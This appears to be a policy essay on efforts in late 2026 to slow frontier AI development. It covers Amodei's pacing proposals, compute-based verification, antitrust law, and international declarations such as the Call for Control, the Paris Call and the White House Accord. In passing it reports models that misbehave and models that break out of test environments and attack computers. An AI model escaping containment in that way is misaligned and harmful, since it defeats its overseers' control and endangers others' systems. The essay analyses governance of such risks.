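Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Like Berg's group, he wants time for a particular purpose. But Berg's group needed only months to arrange a meeting and write rules, while nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe.

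Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026). Hassabis supported the general direction. But ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while noting that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

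Zuckerberg's position leaves each company to decide when to slow down, so there would be no shared rule to break. It also makes the other companies' promises to slow down riskier to keep, since they cannot expect Meta to slow down with them.

### What companies have agreed since October

The developers have agreed on little that would slow them down. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". The White House Accord had produced promises about controls and audits, and two companies had let evaluators in. By early December, no two companies had announced an agreement to slow down by a stated amount.

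The companies published more detailed proposals. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said each laboratory should prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The same day, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. That week Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

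Anthropic's chief executive asked for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also published on 30 November. Besides risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, he wants a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build later ones. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. A company that finished such a model on 1 March could use it for safety research immediately, but not to develop its successor until 30 April at the earliest. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow that development from 15 March. Older models could still help during the wait, so the proposal would slow AI-assisted AI development without stopping it.

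He also wants an agency to block the training or use of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. Congress would probably have to grant new powers for this. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no American statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability.

Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If so, the main obstacle is getting China to join; if not, he disagrees with campaigners for a moratorium about whether careful companies can make advanced AI safe at all.

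### Checking that a developer has slowed down

Most proposals for a treaty on AI safety limit training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that compute is easier to monitor than most alternatives because it requires physical chips from a few suppliers. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about six days to perform 10²⁵ operations and 58 days to perform 10²⁶. Inspectors who knew how many chips a company had and how long they had been running could estimate the largest model it might have trained.

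The inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A company can use the same machines to train a model, serve customers or let AI agents do research. It may also learn to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes weaker over time. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

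Amodei prefers limits on capability, which are more directly related to the danger. But a company can't measure a model's abilities until it has at least partly trained the model, and the results may be ambiguous. An agreement could use the amount of compute to decide which training runs inspectors should watch, and capability tests to decide whether a model's development may continue.

OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure and asked others to do the same. The figures are comparable only if companies use the same text and divide it the same way. They also would not reflect many improvements from later training, when a model learns to solve problems or use tools.

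The waiting period may be the easiest rule to check, because embedded evaluators could examine records of which models staff and agents used for research. Measuring the overall speed of progress is much harder. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, for example, was too imprecise to use for enforcing a narrow speed limit.

Companies can admit evaluators without government help, but only governments can compel unwilling companies or arrange inspections across borders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the research nonprofit MIRI, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China to restrict AI training and dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the two governments do not trust each other.

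### Competition law

Agreements to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. For others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

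In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a professional society that had stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would face less legal risk if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable, but then no company would have a promise from its rivals to wait.

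Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not claim that the safety concerns are false. Amodei had written that some talks would require a waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

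Endorsing an essay isn't necessarily an agreement, and Google's later releases make it harder to argue that the company joined one. The lawsuit could still discourage further talks, because the consumers who filed it want triple damages. Precise public promises would help rival developers trust one another, but would also give plaintiffs better evidence of a deal.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials doubt the companies need one. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that existing law allows legitimate work on safety.

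Antitrust law probably allows AI companies to share information on attacks or faulty safeguards. Official guidance from 2014 supports similar exchanges in cybersecurity, but it does not clearly cover agreements about when to train or release a model. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but consumers could still sue. Companies that want more certainty need Congress to pass either an antitrust exemption or a law that imposes the slowdown directly, which would remove the need for an agreement among them.

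### Investors

Investors may object when a company gives up a lead they paid for. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, and eleven days later it disclosed the training delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay.

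A company can partly protect itself from shareholder pressure without government help. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. A company can also warn investors in advance that it may delay products. Neither measure stops shareholders from selling, so a law that makes competitors wait too would reduce the pressure more. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he could slow development even if other shareholders objected.

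Amodei thinks competition for staff can instead push companies toward safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. This may work for a practice such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to make a company give up months of progress, because the delay could put off recruits who want to work on the best models.

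### Chinese and open-weight developers

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, each extra month for safety research shortens that lead by a month. Gaining the year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore eliminate the lead. Chinese progress might also slow, since developers there learn from American models, but Amodei's plan cannot rely on this.

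He wants to keep the lead by tightening controls on advanced chips and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, while the US government seeks safety agreements with Beijing. The controls and the agreements both require governments, and they could work against each other. Chinese officials may suspect that Washington wants them to accept limits that keep China behind. A shared rule that both countries could verify would be more reassuring, but it would require much more cooperation than the hotline for AI incidents that they have agreed to set up.

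Open-weight models are a problem even within one country because a developer cannot enforce a waiting period on downloaded copies. An agreement would therefore have to apply before release. Amodei's proposed law would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, but safety advocates worry that people can remove the safeguards from smaller models too.

### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

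Critics suspect that the largest companies want rules their competitors cannot afford. Il Foglio argues that a company gains an advantage when the government imposes on everyone else a burden the company has already accepted. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs more easily than start-ups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar charge and predicts that the rules will hurt newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have power over AI.

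The charge that safety rules can protect the leading companies is more convincing for some rules than for others. It fits audits and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionately more. A limit on how fast companies develop the most capable models, by contrast, lets those that are behind catch up. But if all the leading companies slow down together, they could save money and keep their relative positions, which is why competition officials worry about such agreements.

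Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against the most cynical interpretation, because the company held back before any law required its rivals to do the same. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape lawsuits merely by complying with the new rules. He now wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, whereas Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have replaced parts of state law.

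*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and argues for a different structure for safety talks. Companies could make their talks more credible by admitting smaller developers and outside experts and publishing what they discuss, but this would not answer Sacks's objection about costs. A government could answer it by exempting companies below a capability threshold and paying for their tests, and could let an agency with no stake in any developer set that threshold.

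## What smaller states supply, and what the great powers can block

AI developers that want to slow down together need governments to settle the competition law questions and arrange inspections abroad. The American and Chinese governments had done neither by early December 2026. Twenty other countries called for tighter control of frontier AI in September, and six states signed a declaration with AI companies in November. These governments can provide some of the backing that a great power would otherwise give a norm. But they have few frontier models of their own to test, and that autumn the White House cut off Britain's early access to American models for about two weeks.

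### Replacing a sponsor's five contributions

Convening power is the easiest of the five for a smaller state to replace, as President Macron's November meeting showed. But attending does not commit leaders to anything. ABC Color lists leaders from eight foreign countries at the meeting, and those from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not sign.

Smaller states can also supply money. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

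Legal force is much scarcer. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The fine matters only to companies that want to sell in Europe, and only if the Commission will risk American retaliation to impose it. The United Nations cannot make up for these limits, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision of the Security Council.

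Some middle powers could offer inducements through their investments. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and since 2023 it has told company boards what it expects of them on responsible AI. With a stake of that size, the fund can get a hearing but can rarely decide a shareholder vote.

The Netherlands could in theory impose the most powerful penalty, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports to China, largely at American urging, but has never threatened to withhold machines to slow American AI. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks it would be "economically suicidal" to use it.

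### The Call for Control

The president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
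2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

News reports gave different numbers of signatories. The Finnish page lists 22 names, matching the count of 22 leaders in Hindustan Times. But Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries and the Commission, not the 22 countries reported in headlines. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. She may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight.

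The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, a much more varied group than those who wrote the American and European rules. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain and France had their own plans. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027, and Macron held his meeting in Paris seven weeks later. Middle powers that each want to host the agreement may divide support among several texts.

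The leaders' request for "mandatory" testing also has limited force. They addressed it to companies, which cannot make testing compulsory for anyone else, and did not promise to pass laws themselves. Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The other twelve would need new laws, and most have no frontier developer to regulate.

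The UN secretary-general welcomed the idea of a new institution. An institution that verifies anything would need access to records and computers in the United States and China, so it could not start without both countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had a great power's support from the start. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it opened in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

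### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is unusual because states, companies and civil society groups signed the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The United States, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which took part; China |
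| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with six smaller firms: Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs | Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | CeSIA, which criticised the text |

Five of the six states had already signed the Call for Control. France was the only new signatory, and 15 countries that had signed in September, including Germany, did not sign this time. Several companies went further than their governments: Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Synthesia (Britain) and Sakana AI (Japan). But their signatures matter less than Google's would have. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Black Forest Labs makes image models, so neither is likely to build a system that breaks out of a test environment.

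Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that no official EU representative took part when Macron gathered the companies. The EU is the one body outside the great powers that can impose large fines on these companies.

Besides the public repository of test results, the signatories made these promises, as the Canadian text and ABC Color describe them:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It will concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.
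- They will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, strengthen internal oversight, and have a way to shut their systems down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

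The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise is a serious duty in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the AI Act applies, but it adds little in the United States, where most frontier developers are, because no federal authority has set binding safety standards for their models.

The two official copies differ by one word. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas where the meeting agreed quick results were urgent. The Canadian version leaves it out. The reason is unclear, but verification, a way to tell whether signatories keep their promises, is what critics found missing.

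CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA had helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so it was judging the Paris text against its own demand for limits. Its criticism is still accurate, because a developer could admit outside experts, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking any promise made in Paris.

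Negotiators often accept weak terms to bring in more members, as they did with the Paris Call of 2018. Macron's 2026 declaration also had weak terms, but Google and Meta did not join, though they still could because the text remains open. The declaration lacks the strict rules of the landmine treaty, which Canada helped to create, and so far it also lacks the membership that might have justified softer ones.

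### Who had asked first

Researchers, companies and campaigners had made most of these demands years earlier. In 2020 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, launched a public database of AI incidents. In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI would eventually need an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 campaign groups sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it.

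| Demand | An earlier non-state version | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Tests of GPT-4 in early 2023 by the group that became METR | Yes, and mandatory | Yes, without a duty to test before each release |
| Shared incident reports | Partnership on AI's database, 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds that trigger action | ARC Evals' proposal, 2023 | Yes, to convene states | No shared thresholds |
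| International body | OpenAI founders' proposal, 2023 | To explore | To study, for cooperation on incidents |
| Ability to shut systems down | Sponsors of SB 1047, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Letter by 13 AI company employees, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Bans on dangerous uses or abilities | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | No | No |

An earlier document did not necessarily influence a later one, since officials and researchers were discussing many of these ideas together. The evidence of influence is stronger where documents overlap. The leaders' September text echoes a sentence from the AI employees' July letter, and the Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments, which grew out of the companies' own safety policies.

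The governments that signed accepted most of the demands about testing, reporting and disclosure, which were less burdensome, but left out those that would forbid a developer to build or release something. Non-state actors can therefore claim credit for much of the content of both texts, but not for any such prohibition.

### The UN panel and the network of institutes

A norm about dangerous capabilities needs people whom many governments trust to say what is dangerous. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for this purpose in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and do not cover military AI. Their annual report must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

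Washington could not veto the panel, which shows that other states can build such a body over a great power's objection. Its members come from every region, including China, which gives it a standing that Western safety groups lack. But it has no right to examine unreleased models or companies' incident records, so it has to summarise what others have found. Much of the relevant evidence belongs to a few companies.

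National AI safety institutes do their own testing. In November 2024, ten of these institutes or equivalent government bodies formed an international network at a meeting in San Francisco. The United States was a founder, but China was not a member. The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same downloadable model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. This work is necessary because a threshold is of little use if competent testers disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

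The Paris signatories want the network to make test results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Countries can agree on methods without adopting common rules. According to Libnanews, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi praised technical cooperation but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

Institutes are financially independent of the companies they test, which is hard for many private evaluators. But institutes still need a company's permission to see a model before its release, and an American company may need the US government's permission to grant that access.

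### Leicht's case for national interest

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates are wrong to treat middle powers mainly as a way to put pressure on American and Chinese developers. He expects European enforcement to fail once it becomes burdensome, because a developer can ask the US administration to intervene. He sees no way for a UN agreement on red lines to constrain a US government that does not want it.

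He also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import and middle-power governments stop listening to advocates who want to use national influence for a global cause. He thinks advocates should help these governments with problems they already regard as their own: defending against criminals who misuse AI, keeping income and jobs from moving to American companies, and avoiding conflicts that unequal access to AI might cause.

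Leicht wrote before the two declarations of 2026, and events have only partly supported him. He seems right about what governments spend money on. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a task force to protect government systems. NDTV Profit reports that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. The leaders who signed the Call for Control also pursued their own countries' interests by asking for wider access to AI's benefits and to trusted evaluation.

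But the summer's break-ins weaken his distinction between national interest and influence over developers. If a model in a Californian test environment can attack computers anywhere, Norway has a national interest in how the developer contains it. A government may reasonably respond by seeking both better defences at home and outside testing. His prediction about European enforcement will not get a real test until the Commission demands something expensive from an American developer.

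### Britain loses and regains early access

In late September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays British and American press reports, says the administration argued that the United States should check the models first because the developers are American. Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. NDTV Profit reported that the companies were to wait until US authorities considered the models secure. That sounds more like a demand to check the models first than a permanent ban, although the British could not know how long they would have to wait.

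The companies reportedly did not object. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it in a speech the next day. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Kommersant reports that the institute will again see models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

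The press reports describe a request and mention no legal order. The companies had reason to comply anyway, because the government had already acted against Anthropic twice that year, and a request can be enough when a government has recently imposed penalties.

In this dispute, Washington contested which outsiders should test and in what order, not whether they should test at all. METR, an American nonprofit, had an easier time than the friendly British government, since Anthropic announced METR's embedded team on 15 October, only days after Britain regained its access. American private evaluators may therefore be able to work where foreign officials cannot, but their nationality would make them less credible in Beijing.

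Britain had some bargaining power of its own, because its institute has expertise that developers value and its government is a close American ally. Kenya and Kazakhstan, which signed the Call for Control, could expect much less from a similar appeal to Washington.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, around the time of its request about Britain, the White House endorsed outside evaluation for American companies. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

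1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It makes sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone repairs any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

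The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The government appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and agree on what the evaluator will examine.

Nearly everything in the four layers already existed. Companies had promised to monitor dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies since 2023, and METR and others had argued for outside evaluation for at least as long. The White House therefore adopted a norm that others had made, but left out the parts that would let the public judge a company. The auditors report to the board, and no agreed threshold requires the company to stop. Both omissions suit the companies, and the second also suits an administration that opposes slowing down.

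A great power can add important signatories. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. The Paris signatories promised more, including publishing some test results and protecting whistleblowers. However, for a norm that fails if one leading developer ignores it, the four missing signatures matter more than most of the names on the Paris list.

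Trump's position may also be shifting. On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not. If the duty became enforceable, a great power would be requiring the incident reporting that campaigners have demanded, though compliance with several of their other requests would remain voluntary.

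### Washington and Beijing talk

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of the same norms directly. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, by Berkowitz (2026), reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

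The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a fairly ambitious agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to share testing methods and set up the alert channel. Sharing these methods would bring the dialogue close to what scientists from both countries have requested since 2023.

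Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control.

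As of early December, the Shenzhen talks were the clearest exchange on AI between the two governments, but neither had announced a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen or any shared test or threshold. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

Trump sent mixed signals about what he would accept. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that he would accept limits he negotiates with Xi but not limits written by a UN body or a group of smaller states. That would leave the countries behind the Call for Control with little say over the rules they requested.

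The United States and China kept competing over chips throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Officials who believe this have little reason to tell their Chinese counterparts exactly how American developers test their best systems.

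### How far China takes part

Chinese scientists helped write the joint red lines of 2024 and have joined these efforts more readily than Chinese companies have. In February 2025 a group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to give foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. The association does not belong to the international network of safety institutes.

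Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the government before releasing generative AI services to the public, if those services could influence public opinion. The official tests have dealt mainly with illegal or politically unacceptable content, while campaigners worry most about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A Chinese developer can therefore have long experience of compulsory testing without having published how it checks for those dangers.

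The Chinese government also prefers forums that states control. It supports a leading role for the United Nations, and in July 2025 it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Foreign nonprofits would have less influence in such forums than they had over American companies' safety policies. Their best way to influence Chinese developers may be to work with Chinese scientists, who can bring testing methods to officials in Beijing. If those officials adopt the methods and require them, developers will probably comply, whether or not the original proponents persuaded them.
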